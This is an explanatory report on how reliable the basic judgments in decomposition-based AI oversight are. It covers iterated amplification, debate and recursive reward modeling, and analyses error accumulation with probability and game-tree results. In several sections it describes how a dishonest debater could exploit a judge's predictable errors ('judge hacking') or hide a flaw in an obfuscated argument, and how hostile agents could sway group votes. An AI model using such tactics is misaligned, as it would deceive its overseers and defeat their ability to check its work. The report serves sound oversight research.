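# Reliability of the basic judgments in decomposition-based AI oversight

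## How oversight by decomposition works and where its basic judgments sit

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor judge the work of a more capable AI system. Developers want these methods because they train AI models partly on human judgments. A model produces an answer, a person rates it, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Once the work becomes too difficult for the rater to judge, the ratings stop tracking quality. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that people may be unable to tell whether a superhuman system's behaviour is desirable, or even whether the system's justification for it is sound.

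Suppose an AI system has written a 400-page report concluding that a new blood-pressure drug is safer than the one doctors now prescribe. No single reader has time to rerun the statistics, check every patient table and look up the references to see whether that conclusion is justified, and a reader who skims will mostly be judging how competent the prose sounds. But a person can answer many narrower questions in minutes, such as whether the table on page 212 lists 41 cases of fainting, as the summary states.

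Decomposition means breaking a question into subquestions whose answers together settle it, then breaking those up in turn until each piece is small enough to judge directly. The result is a tree with the original question at the root. The direct judgments at the ends of its branches are leaf judgments, and the person or model who makes them is the judge. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the hope that scalable oversight can reduce hard problems to easier ones on which human judgment is dependable. If human judgment isn't dependable on the easier problems either, the answers higher in the tree have little support.

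### Four ways to build the tree

Factored cognition is the general idea behind decomposition, and it doesn't require AI. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from the research nonprofit Ought, asks the reader to imagine having fifteen minutes, a computer, and the ability to delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has fifteen minutes. If the copies can delegate too, two rounds of delegation put 10,000 people to work at the bottom level. The idealised version is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates that same person, who can also consult the machine, and so on down. In the drug report example, the person at the top never reads the 400 pages. They ask whether the trials were sound and whether the analysis fits the data, and other people split those questions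 further. Someone far below makes the leaf judgment after receiving page 212 and one sentence from the summary, without knowing what either is for.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned such a tree into a training method called iterated amplification. A human expert takes a question, puts subquestions to several copies of the current model, and uses the replies to decide on an answer. The model then learns to predict the answer this team would give, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. At the start the model answers at random, so the expert must answer the easy questions alone. In the drug case, the expert would compare tables with sentences in the early rounds. Later the model would do the comparing, and the expert would ask it about whole trials. To save the expert's time, a second model learns to imitate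 the expert's part and produces the training data. The leaf judgments therefore come from a person at first, and later from models that have learned from that person and picked up any habitual misreadings.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method in which two models take turns making short statements and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss. The debate follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments, so nobody has to write out the whole tree. For example, one debater defends the drug report's conclusion, and the other objects that the summary undercounts fainting. After some back and forth, their disagreement narrows to page 212, which the judge checks before ruling. The judge is a person or, because human time is expensive, a model trained to predict how a person would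 rule. The path ends when one of the debaters sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind, which may be well after the judge first felt sure.

In recursive reward modeling, a reward model learns from a user's feedback how good an outcome is, then supplies the scores used to train an agent. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed training agents this way first on narrow tasks, then using them to help the user evaluate a broader one. In one of their examples, an agent writes research papers, and an assistant reviews whether the experiments were done correctly and whether the text reflects the results. For the drug report, an assistant trained on the user's ratings of earlier table checks might check the tables. The user makes the leaf judgments when rating the simplest assistants without help. On broader tasks, the user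 still gives the verdict but relies increasingly on what the assistants report.

### Three places for a mistake

A wrong verdict on the drug report can come from an error in a leaf judgment, such as a misread table, or from the choice of subquestions. If nobody asks whether the trials excluded patients over seventy, the verdict may be worthless for the people most likely to faint, even if every answer in the tree is correct. Leike and colleagues insist that the user's breakdown of an evaluation be exhaustive, because an agent may push any unassessed aspect in an undesirable direction. They suggest having one agent propose the breakdown and another look for what it leaves out. The problem is worse in debate, because a dishonest debater also chooses subquestions and may produce an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument split into so many plausible steps that nobody can find the faulty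 one with reasonable effort.

An aggregation rule combines the answers to subquestions into an answer to the question above them, for example by requiring all of them to be true or by taking the majority answer. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors in individual pieces of research from errors in combining them. In its example of the second kind, ten papers each offer evidence that a new AI model is not pursuing a hidden objective but, unknown to the reader, all ten share one assumption. A reader who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident, even if no single paper overstated its case, because a mistake in that assumption could undermine all ten.

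Irving and colleagues noticed part of this difficulty in 2018. A debater can summarise many lines of evidence and let the opponent attack any part of the summary. They expected this to work when the considerations combine in a simple way, such as by addition, but did not know whether it would work in general. Bowkis and colleagues state more bluntly that existing methods have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers whose errors depend on one another.

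The schemes rely on people to different degrees at these three places. Irving and colleagues compare debate with amplification by splitting the work among an Answerer, a Questioner who picks subquestions, and a Checker who turns the replies into a final answer. In ordinary amplification, a person or a model imitating one fills both of the last two roles. In debate, an opponent trained to win asks the questions, and only the judge has to be human or humanlike. Debate therefore doesn't need a person who can think of the right subquestion, which is an important advantage with a 400-page report, but it lets a contestant decide what the judge looks at.

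Judging and combining are less separate than a tree diagram suggests, because combining subanswers can also require judgment. If two trials of a drug were sound and one was not, no mechanical rule can determine whether the drug is safer. A person has to weigh the results in a single step, much as they would weigh a leaf question. Christiano and colleagues similarly observe that an expert comparing two designs for a public transit system must still make value judgments about cost, risk and benefit, even with a complete set of subanswers.

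### What the 2018 papers assumed about the judge

According to Bowkis and colleagues, current methods, including all three 2018 proposals, assume that a single human can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. This describes the formal arguments accurately but is a little unfair to the prose around them.

Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. Their mathematical analogy replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm that returns true or false, which leaves no room for fatigue or prejudice, but they also discuss at length how real people might fall short. People show belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion rather than by its logic. A judge who can check any one step may be unable to follow a debate a hundred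 statements long. Irving and colleagues suppose that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit debate, and they leave open whether humans are above it. If humans are not, they suggest taking majority votes among randomly chosen judges, giving better judges more weight, training judges, or learning which questions to keep away from them.

The premise about lies depends as much on the judge as on the debaters, because a refutation only counts if the judge accepts it. If a judge always reads "41 per 1,000" as 41 percent, an honest debater who directs that judge to the right table loses the debate.

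Amplification relies on a different assumption, that a person can coordinate several copies of a model so that together they do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues require only that the collaboration help at all, even if it is wildly inefficient. Their paper offers little evidence on the reliability of leaf judgments, because in their experiments a hand-written algorithm played the human and elementary questions about the facts of a problem automatically received the correct answer. They say that the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

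Leike and colleagues state two assumptions, that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They concede that yes-or-no questions can be an exception to the second, since checking a bare "yes" takes about as much work as finding the answer. "Is the conclusion justified?" is such a question. They propose that the user also ask for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. They consider it an important open question whether a narrower agent's mistakes cause larger ones in the next agent, or whether training can dampen them.

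Most of these premises are comparisons: harder to lie than to refute, better together than alone, easier to evaluate than to produce. They leave open how often the judge has to be right. Checking page 212 is much easier than writing the drug report, but a tired reader might still get it wrong one time in ten. The 2025 safety case by Buhl and colleagues makes the judge's reliability an explicit condition, which they call "good human input". Human judgments, or simulated ones, must reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions that judges actually receive. Bowkis and colleagues expect some subquestions to remain hard enough that experts disagree. They think decomposition still helps as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they consider how far that holds for AI safety research an open question.

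### Random, systematic and correlated errors

Random errors vary from one asking to the next. Someone adding up a long grocery bill in their head will sometimes make a mistake, and adding it up again will usually reveal it. Systematic errors recur every time, or nearly every time, so asking again does not help. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will keep giving that answer. Correlated errors are mistakes that different judges tend to make on the same questions. If two drivers use the same outdated map, both will recommend the bridge that closed last year, so asking the second driver won't reveal the first one's mistake.

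*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from AISI, makes the first distinction more exact. It models the human as an oracle, which a procedure can question but not look inside, and which draws each answer from a probability distribution. If a judge answers a certain yes-or-no question correctly four times in five, asking it many times and taking the most common answer removes the noise. If the judge is correct only one time in five, the same procedure becomes more likely to return the wrong answer the more times it asks. For systematic error, the post proposes asking different questions that lead to the same conclusion without relying on the judgments the judge gets wrong. For the drug report, that might mean checking the fainting count against hospital records instead of showing the judge the same table again.

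AISI's agenda lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic human error. Many people share the same biases, so individuals' systematic errors become correlated across a panel. Bowkis and colleagues name shared weights (the numerical values a model learns in training), data and training processes as further sources of correlated error among models. They add that errors in research can also be correlated because the research relies on the same methods and concepts.

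### Why fewer questions mean heavier answers

Human attention is scarce, so designers try to ask as little of the judge as they can. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows in a mathematical model how little the judge may need to read. One debater writes out every step of a long computation, and the other either accepts it or names a single step as wrong. The judge then reads that step's location, its claimed result and its two inputs. For a computation of about a million steps, this comes to 23 bits, 20 to locate the step and three to check it.

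The judge in that model never misreads a bit. If a real judge gets the single check wrong, the whole debate is decided wrongly, because there are no other answers to outvote the mistake. If a reviewer instead checks 200 entries in the drug report and goes by the majority, a dozen mistakes would probably not change the result. But checking more entries is not automatically safer, because the effect of a mistake also depends on how the answers are combined. If all 200 entries must pass, one mistaken "no" rejects a good report.

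Training also makes each basic judgment matter more. In the amplification experiments, between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the stand-in for the human were enough for tasks on which ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked examples. The model therefore generalises from each of the human's decisions to many cases the human never sees, and it spreads bad decisions as readily as good ones. Leike and colleagues describe the user's feedback in their own scheme as "increasingly leveraged", and that leverage also magnifies mistakes in the feedback.

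In debate, the debaters steer towards the one question that reaches the judge, so it is not a random sample. A debater who knows where the judge tends to err has an incentive to steer there. Winning the judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors, instead of by being right, is called judge hacking.

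## How random mistakes accumulate or cancel in a tree of judgments

A verdict can be wrong even if nobody exploits the judge. People misread tables and skip lines, and a tree of hundreds of judgments is bound to contain some of these mistakes. We can calculate the harm they do with elementary probability if we assume that they are random and independent, and that each judgment has the same probability ε of being wrong. Real judges violate all of these assumptions to some degree, but the simple case shows how much the harm depends on the aggregation rule.

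### When every piece must be right

Suppose a conclusion about the drug report depends on n checks, and a mistake in any of them ruins it. If each check independently goes wrong with probability ε, all n go right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and at least one goes wrong with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ten checks and a 1 percent error rate, at least one goes wrong 9.6 percent of the time.

The chance of failure rises quickly as the tree grows. If every question splits into four and this repeats for three levels, there are 64 leaf judgments, and at the same 1 percent error rate the whole tree fails 47 percent of the time. If the people who combine the answers also make mistakes 1 percent of the time, there are 85 possible errors and the failure rate is 57 percent. To keep the 64-leaf tree's failure rate to 5 percent, judges would have to err only about once in 1,250 judgments. In a tree with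 10,000 people at the bottom, like the one in Ought's thought experiment, they would have to err only about once in 195,000.

These figures assume that any single mistake makes the final answer wrong. That is right for a long calculation in which each step uses the one before, but too pessimistic for some yes-or-no questions. Suppose a reviewer approves the drug report only if all 64 entries pass. The reviewer will reject a sound report after even one false alarm, which happens 47 percent of the time. But if one entry is wrong, the reviewer will approve the report only by missing that entry and raising no false alarms about the other 63, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.99⁶³, or about half a percent. An overseer who mainly fears approving something dangerous might accept these error rates, although a process that rejects nearly half of all sound reports would be hard to use.

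Mistakes can also cancel. Suppose fifty people pass a yes-or-no answer up a chain, and each has a 1 percent chance of reversing it. The chance of at least one reversal is 39 percent, but the final answer is wrong only 32 percent of the time, because a second reversal undoes the first. John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) derives the same pattern for a memory device that must keep refreshing a stored signal. At each step, the signal's advantage over a coin flip is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the chance of an error at that step. Cancellation slows this decay but doesn't stop it, so the accuracy of a long enough chain still falls to that of a coin flip.

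### When the majority decides

If three judges answer the same question and each errs independently with probability ε, the majority answer is wrong when exactly two err, which has probability 3ε²(1 − ε), or when all three err, which has probability ε³. The total is 3ε² − 2ε³. Taking the majority answer therefore reduces an error rate of 10 percent to 2.8 percent, and an error rate of 1 percent to about 0.03 percent.

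If the overseer of the 64-leaf tree puts every leaf question to three judges and takes the majority answer, the number of leaf judgments rises from 64 to 192 and the failure rate falls from 47 percent to just under 2. That improvement is well worth the extra judgments, and researchers have used similar voting to help language models complete tasks of a million small steps.

How much repeated voting helps depends on how the errors are spread over the questions. Suppose a judge is wrong 10 percent of the time on average. If the chance of error is 10 percent on every question, a majority vote of three lowers the error rate to 2.8 percent. But if the judge is wrong 80 percent of the time on a misleading tenth of the questions and about 2 percent of the time on the rest, the average is still 10 percent and voting lowers it only to 9.1 percent. Voting removes nearly all the mistakes on the easy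 questions but raises the error rate on the misleading ones from 80 percent to almost 90. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much repetition will help, unless someone has also asked the judge the same questions repeatedly.

### When the vote counter also makes mistakes

So far somebody has counted the votes perfectly. Von Neumann wanted to know how a machine or a nervous system could work reliably if every part in it sometimes malfunctions, including the parts that correct the others. His basic component is a majority gate, a device with three inputs that passes on whichever value at least two of them carry. With probability ε, the gate malfunctions and passes on the opposite. If each input is independently wrong with probability η, the output is wrong with probability

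ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The last bracket is the majority formula again, and the rest accounts for the gate's own mistakes. When the outputs of such gates become the inputs of further gates, layer after layer, the error rate settles at

½ × (1 − √((1 − 6ε) / (1 − 2ε))),

provided that the original inputs were right more often than not and that ε is below 1/6. At 1/6 or above, each layer of voting makes a partly reliable answer less reliable, and the answer drifts towards a coin flip.

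| Error rate of each majority gate | Error rate after many layers of voting |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 8% | 10.7% |
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 15% | 31.1% |
| 16.7% (1/6) | 50% |

The right-hand figure is always larger because a single gate produces the final output and nothing corrects that gate's errors. Von Neumann observed that such a system cannot be more reliable than its last component. If the person at the top misreads the summary of findings on the drug report one time in a hundred, the verdict will be wrong at least about that often, however carefully hundreds of people checked the report.

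Von Neumann avoided depending on a single last component by sending each message on a bundle of many lines, which counts as a "yes" if nearly all of its lines carry one. The equivalent in human oversight would be a panel at every node of the tree, including the top, with software to count the votes. But three lines that branch off from one gate always agree, so together they provide no more information than one line. His design therefore has to shuffle the lines between layers to keep them independent.

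Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that the limit of 1/6 applies to all three-input gates, not only majority gates. If the gates err at that rate or higher, no arrangement of them can reliably compute every yes-or-no function. The proof covers circuits in which each gate passes its result to only one other gate, as in a decomposition tree. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the exact limit for gates with any odd number of inputs. It is about 23 percent for five inputs and 27 percent for seven, and it approaches one half as the number of inputs grows. In these theorems, "reliable" means only that the output is more likely to be right than wrong by some fixed margin, whatever the inputs are.

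A designer should not plan around 1/6, because the proof that reliable computation is possible just below that limit needs gates that fail at a constant and exactly known rate, and no group of human judges does that. If the designer knows only an upper bound on the gates' error rate, the best guarantee that Hajek and Weller could cite requires that bound to be below 8.4 percent. They left open whether reliable computation is possible in this case between 8.4 percent and 1/6. Von Neumann's own construction needed an error rate below 0.73 percent, and to reach a final error rate of 2 percent, its components could fail only 0.41 percent of the time. It also roughly tripled the number of components for each extra level of depth, which he called impractical.

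His construction is so demanding because most steps in a computation do not repeat a question. Voting reduces error only when the three inputs ought to agree. When a gate combines answers to three different questions, the general bound on its error rate is ε + 3η, which is always larger than the error rate η of its inputs. Only steps that repeat work remove the error that reasoning steps add, and most nodes in a decomposition tree are reasoning steps. For example, whether the drug trials were sound and whether the analysis fits the data are different questions, so a correct answer to one cannot outvote a wrong answer to the other. Decomposition therefore provides no redundancy unless someone adds it by asking the same question more than once.

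These limits carry over only partly to a human who combines answers. Suppose three teams assess the drug separately, and a person reads their write-ups and reports what most of them concluded. If each team ends with a plain "safer" or "not safer", software can do the counting and the person's error rate doesn't matter. If the person has to decide whether two differently worded conclusions agree, that person acts as the gate. The limits are then relevant but don't apply exactly, because a gate malfunctions with the same probability whatever its inputs, while a person is more likely to go wrong when a mistaken write-up is also persuasive. The theorems are better read as a warning that adding layers of review can make things worse than as a standard for how accurate reviewers must be.

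### Reliability amplification

Paul Christiano took up the same problem for AI agents in 2016. He called any procedure that combines many weak agents into a slower but stronger one "capability amplification". Done naively, this reduces reliability, because if each of ten decisions has a 1 percent chance of being bad, their combination is bad about 10 percent of the time. Repeating the procedure soon brings the probability of failure close to 1, even if it began extremely small. To counter this, Christiano proposed "reliability amplification", a procedure that turns an agent that usually works into one that works much more reliably.

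His model assumes a worse kind of failure than a tired reader's mistakes with a table. Each agent the overseer draws is well-intentioned with probability 1 − ε and actively trying to do harm with probability ε. The overseer draws three agents and lets them talk for a while. Each agent proposes an action, then votes for every proposal it approves of. The overseer picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

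If all three agents are well-intentioned, the outcome is fine. If two or more are hostile, the procedure fails, but the probability of this is only about 3ε². Any improvement therefore depends on the case with one hostile agent, which has a probability of about 3ε. Picking a proposal at random would then select the hostile one a third of the time, so the overall failure rate would still be ε. To lower it, the two good agents must be better than chance at recognising each other or good proposals. Even a modest advantage reduces the failure rate, and repeating the procedure could reduce it a great deal.

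Engineers have long run a computation three times and taken the majority result, which works because correct runs all give the same result. Open-ended questions, however, have many acceptable answers. In Christiano's example, an agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. Three such agents will almost always give three different answers. If the agents with good answers have no way to agree on one, voting can't identify the bad answer, and the error rate stays at 1 percent no matter how many agents vote.

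A sequence of decisions is harder still. Suppose three agents each draw up a plan for investigating the drug, and they vote for the first step of one plan, which is to request hospital records. The group now depends on the agent that knows why the records were needed. If that agent fails at the next step, the other two cannot continue a plan they do not understand, so the group has no real redundancy. Christiano concluded that the agents must be able to work out a shared plan, including any private reasoning behind it, so that any of them could continue. It would also be enough for pairs of agents to share a plan if the third could arbitrate between them later.

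The agents' abilities also have to be roughly balanced. An ε chance of a malicious superintelligence in a group of otherwise friendly humans is hardly better than an ε chance of a malicious superintelligence alone, because the superintelligence would probably dominate the discussion. Even when it cannot get its own proposal chosen, it can tip the choice between the other two. The good agents can compensate by favouring the better proposal, but only if they can see what is wrong with the worse one. This balance is hard to achieve in scalable oversight, where the supervisor is weaker than the AI it supervises. It is easier to achieve among copies of one model, which are equally able but also likely to share mistakes.

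Ordinary redundancy triples the total work but leaves the quality of each run unchanged. In Christiano's scheme, however, each agent spends part of its limited time criticising the others' proposals, so it has less time for the question itself. Reliability amplification therefore makes the system more reliable but somewhat less capable, while capability amplification does the reverse. The plan works only if alternating the two produces a net gain in both reliability and capability.

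In the best case, a majority vote of three reduces the failure rate from ε to around 3ε². Suppose each round of capability amplification relies on ten decisions, followed by such a vote on the outcome. If an agent starts with a failure rate of 0.1 percent, the ten decisions raise it to 1 percent and the vote lowers it to 0.03 percent, so the agent ends the round more reliable than it began. If it starts at 1 percent, the rate rises to 9.6 percent and the vote lowers it only to 2.6 percent. The break-even point is a starting rate of about a third of one percent. Below that, each full round improves reliability, and developers can run as many rounds as they need to make up for the capability lost to deliberation.

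Christiano expected the less favourable case, in which good agents recognise each other only imperfectly. Each round of reliability amplification then divides the failure rate by some fixed factor R and lowers capability by Δ, while each round of capability amplification multiplies the failure rate by R′ and raises capability by Δ′. Capability and reliability can both rise over time if Δ′/log R′ is greater than Δ/log R. For example, if a capability step makes failure nine times as likely and a reliability step makes it a third as likely, two reliability steps are needed to restore the failure rate after each capability step. The scheme then makes progress only if one capability step adds more capability than two reliability steps remove. Christiano thought it quite plausible that some procedure meets this condition, but "definitely not a sure thing". If none does, he wrote, cascading failures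 could be fatal to the idea of building a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

An obvious objection is that the scheme assumes the agent has a small chance of failing on any given question. If the agent fails 60 percent of the time on some question, a majority of three fails 65 percent of the time by the same formula, so the procedure makes the agent worse on questions where it already fails most of the time. Christiano assigned such questions to a separate proposal, security amplification, which tries to make them harder to find. Reliability amplification treats failure as a result of the agent's motives that can occur on any question. This model is coherent, but it does not explain where the hostile motive comes from if no particular input triggers it. It also describes human leaf judgments poorly, since some tables are much easier to misread than others.

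### From one trained model to the next

In the distillation step of iterated amplification, a new model learns to imitate the team, so that a single fast model can do the work of many. If the imitation is exact and each answer depends on ten calls to the previous model, all of which must be right, a failure rate of one in 10,000 grows to 0.1 percent after one round, 1 percent after two, 9.5 percent after three and 63 percent after four. Four rounds give the same failure rate as a single tree with 10,000 leaves, so distillation reduces the computation needed without reducing the exposure to error.

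Exact imitation is a pessimistic assumption in one respect. A model that learns from many similar questions and gives the answer it has seen most often may filter out scattered mistakes, much as a majority vote does. It will still reproduce mistakes that recur across its training examples, because it can't distinguish them from correct answers. Imperfect learning also adds new mistakes. Whether a round of training leaves a model more or less reliable than its teachers therefore depends on what kind of mistakes the teachers make.

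Random mistakes by the overseer do less harm in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, than when it learns from examples. Christiano pointed out that if an overseer fails 1 percent of the time, this changes the reward by only 0.01. If a judge gives 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval but presses the wrong button once in a hundred times, a dangerous action earns 0.01 on average instead of 0, and a good one earns 0.99 instead of 1. Training still pushes the model towards the good action because it earns far more reward. A model that imitated the same judge would also copy the wrong button presses, at roughly the rate they occur.

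This reassurance has two limits. First, training never produces behaviour that perfectly maximises reward, so Christiano thought a model trained on rewards might still have some chance of making a bad decision, and amplification could then multiply that chance. Second, the argument holds only if the 1 percent of errors is spread thinly over all actions. If the judge always approves one kind of dangerous action that makes up 1 percent of cases, the average error rate is the same, but that action earns full reward and the model will tend to learn it.

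Recursive reward modeling combines both kinds of exposure, because each agent helps the user evaluate the next. A mistake in the first stage's reward model can teach its agent to repeat an error, such as overlooking missing patients in a table. The error distorts the agent's advice to the user, whose feedback then trains the reward model that the next agent learns from.

In a rough model, whether errors level off or keep growing depends on how many of the assistants' mistakes the user catches. Suppose each stage adds fresh errors at a rate of 1 percent, and the user relies on four assistants from the stage below, any of which can mislead them. If the user catches 80 percent of the assistants' mistakes, each stage inherits 0.8 times the error rate of the one below it, and the total levels off at 5 percent however many stages follow. If the user catches only half, each stage inherits twice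 the error rate of the one below, and the total goes from 1 percent to 3, 7 and 15. In the long run, the user's ability to spot an assistant's mistake matters more than how good the first assistant is. The set-up that Leike and colleagues proposed gives the user some chance to intervene, because the user keeps giving feedback while the reward model and the agent learn at the same time. Keeping the reward model separate from the agent also makes it possible to tell which one has gone wrong.

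Mistakes can also accumulate when a single language model splits up its own work. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) concerns models that hand subtasks to fresh copies of themselves, and it acknowledges that a subtask's mistakes may corrupt the final answer, especially as the recursion gets deeper. A model that writes out one equally long chain of reasoning runs the same risk. The recursive model, however, keeps each subtask's answer and discards the reasoning behind it, so a slip in that reasoning cannot affect other subtasks unless it changes the answer. This makes oversight harder, because whoever receives a wrong answer can no longer check the reasoning to find the mistake.

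### When looking further ahead makes a decision worse

Debate is a two-player game, and researchers on game-playing programs have studied noisy judgments in game trees since around 1980. A chess program cannot follow every line of play to the end, so it uses a procedure called minimax. It looks some number of moves ahead, estimates how good each resulting position is, and passes the estimates back up the tree, assuming each player will choose their best move. In practice, programs that look further ahead play better, and for a long time almost everyone assumed that this must always be true.

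Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found a simple game in which it is false. Judea Pearl had invented the game for another purpose. The board is a grid of randomly placed 1s and 0s. One player cuts the board in half vertically and throws away one half, the other does the same horizontally, and they take turns until one square remains. If it contains a 1, the player who moved last wins. The number of 1s left on the board is a natural estimate of how good a position is for that player.

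Nau calculated how often a program using this estimate chooses correctly when one move wins and the other loses, so that guessing would succeed half the time. Ten moves from the end, a program that looks one move ahead is right 67.5 percent of the time, while one that looks eight moves ahead is right only 58.1 percent of the time. The deeper search does worse even though it uses better estimates, since counting 1s becomes much more accurate as the board shrinks. The search becomes perfect only when it comes within one move of the end.

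A position in a game is lost if every available move loses. If a program examines two losing moves and mistakes either for a winning one, it judges the whole position won, and the chance of this is nearly twice the chance of a single mistake. Error falls when both moves win, because the program then judges the position lost only if it misjudges both. In Pearl's game, however, the increases outweigh the reductions. Pearl showed that, for a class of such games, searching deeper does harm unless the error in the estimates falls by more than half with each extra level.

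The effect disappears under several conditions, and the best-supported one is that neighbouring positions resemble each other. In chess, a strong position mostly leads to other strong positions. Nau built a variant of Pearl's game with this property by making the value of each final square depend on the sum of small random gains and losses along the path to it. In this variant, looking eight moves ahead instead of one, with ten moves left, raised the share of correct choices from 88 percent to 98 percent.

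The number of options at each turn also affects whether searching deeper helps. Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, proved that under certain conditions deeper search leads to worse choices in games with enough options. As the search deepens, every move is more likely to get the same top score, so the program has to choose at random. In his simulations of Pearl's game seven moves from the end, looking five moves ahead instead of one raised correct choices from 76 to 81 percent with two options per turn, but lowered them from 59 to 54 percent with five.

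Pearl also found that the effect vanishes if some lines of play finish at random points higher up the tree. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran a game-playing program with two ways of evaluating positions. Deeper search made the program worse when it recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it could recognise them at various levels.

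Finally, the effect depends on whether the estimates are graded or just "win" and "lose". In *Pathology in heuristic search*, Luštrek (2008) took an older model that showed the effect, replaced its win-or-lose values with real numbers, and added random noise of constant size. The effect disappeared, even though neighbouring positions did not resemble each other. Positions far down the tree are more often clearly won or clearly lost, and moderate noise seldom makes a clear win look like a loss. If the scale has too few steps, the effect returns, because minimax discards extreme values at each level and soon only two values are left.

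Nau also tried a different aggregation rule. His program treated each estimate as a probability of winning and combined the estimates as if they were independent, instead of passing up the best or worst one. In Pearl's game, this removed the effect and produced clearly better choices than minimax. But in a tournament of 3,200 games against a minimax player, the program won only slightly more often, which Nau found disappointing.

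Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, also found situations where the effect occurs outside invented games, in two chess endgames, a modified version of the African board game kalah, and the sliding-tile 8-puzzle. Besides minimax, the effect can occur in Monte Carlo tree search, a newer family of methods that concentrates on promising moves and averages their results, and that contributed to the success of the Go program AlphaGo. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) proved in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that in games where every move but the best one loses, more search can worsen the choice even with perfect evaluations, if the program spreads its effort widely enough over unpromising moves. Similarly unforgiving positions are common in chess. In 40 to 50 percent of the chess positions they sampled, more than nine-tenths of the alternatives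 to the best move reversed the outcome.

None of these papers is about human judges or AI oversight, so applying them to debate is an inference. Debate resembles the bad cases in that the judge gives a win-or-lose verdict, a debater can choose from a huge number of statements, and one faulty step can invalidate an argument even when nearly identical versions are sound. It also has some features of the good cases, since some disputes end early with a fact that anyone can check. Debate aims to make the judge's question easier at every step, and if it becomes easier fast enough, Pearl's condition suggests that longer debates should help. Asking judges for a probability instead of a verdict might also help.

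The comparison fails in one respect, because neither debater can know in advance where a judge will make a random mistake. A program that counts 1s, however, misjudges the same board the same way every time, so its search can choose a move precisely because it leads to a misjudged board. If a debate follows one path to one judgment, and the judge errs there with probability ε, the verdict is wrong with probability ε however many other paths the debaters could have taken. More paths make an error more likely only if a debater can predict which of them lead to a mistake.

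## What the proofs about debate require of the human judge

Chess and Pearl's game are only analogies for debate, but since 2018 computer scientists have proved theorems about debate itself. Each theorem guarantees that an honest debater can win if the debaters, the argument and the judge meet certain conditions. The conditions on debaters and arguments have become more realistic, but the condition on the judge has hardly changed. All the proofs take the judge's answer to a leaf question, or at best the probability of each possible answer, as correct by definition.

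### The judge as an oracle

The proofs come from complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or outside help a problem takes to solve. Like AISI's post on systematic human errors, the proofs model human judgment as an oracle. The oracle here takes any question, written as a string of 0s and 1s, and answers it in a single step with one bit, 1 for yes or 0 for no. For the drug report, the question might contain the table on page 212 and a sentence from the summary, and the answer would be 1 if they agree.

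The proofs can't look inside the oracle because nobody has the program code of human judgment, and this restriction greatly weakens what can be proved with a single prover. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single untrusted prover can convince a fast checker of the result of an enormous computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that this guarantee fails once some steps of the computation are questions to an oracle. Adding a second prover who argues the other side restores much of the guarantee, which is a strong theoretical reason to use two debaters instead of one expert.

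The debaters may also consult the oracle. Their access to it represents an ability, learned in training, to predict what a person would say. Only the judge's questions to the oracle count as human effort.

Unlike a person, an oracle gives answers that depend only on the question as written, and in most of the proofs it gives the same answer every time. The proofs also define the truth about the leaf questions at the bottom of the tree as whatever the oracle answers, so a judge in the model cannot be wrong about them. If a real judge misreads a page, the answer based on that misreading still counts as correct.

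### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Irving and colleagues allowed the judge to be any algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can settle only problems that are quick to solve. If a debater can offer it evidence, it can also settle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Each further exchange of claim and objection lets the judge settle more problems. If the number of exchanges can grow with the question's length, debate between perfect players can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

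One example is counting the prime numbers below 2²⁰ (a little over a million). There are 82,025, but suppose one debater, Alice, says 82,026. She must then say how many primes lie in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong. The other debater, Bob, points to a wrong half, Alice splits that half in turn, and after 20 rounds they disagree about whether one particular number is prime. The judge checks 20 additions and then tests that number. An honest Alice cannot lose this game, because all of her figures are right.

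As in the million-step computation, one wrong check decides the whole debate. If the judge mistakes the last number for a prime, the verdict will be 82,026.

The proof also requires Bob to know which half contains the error, which in this game means counting the primes himself. Irving and colleagues therefore gave both debaters unlimited computing power.

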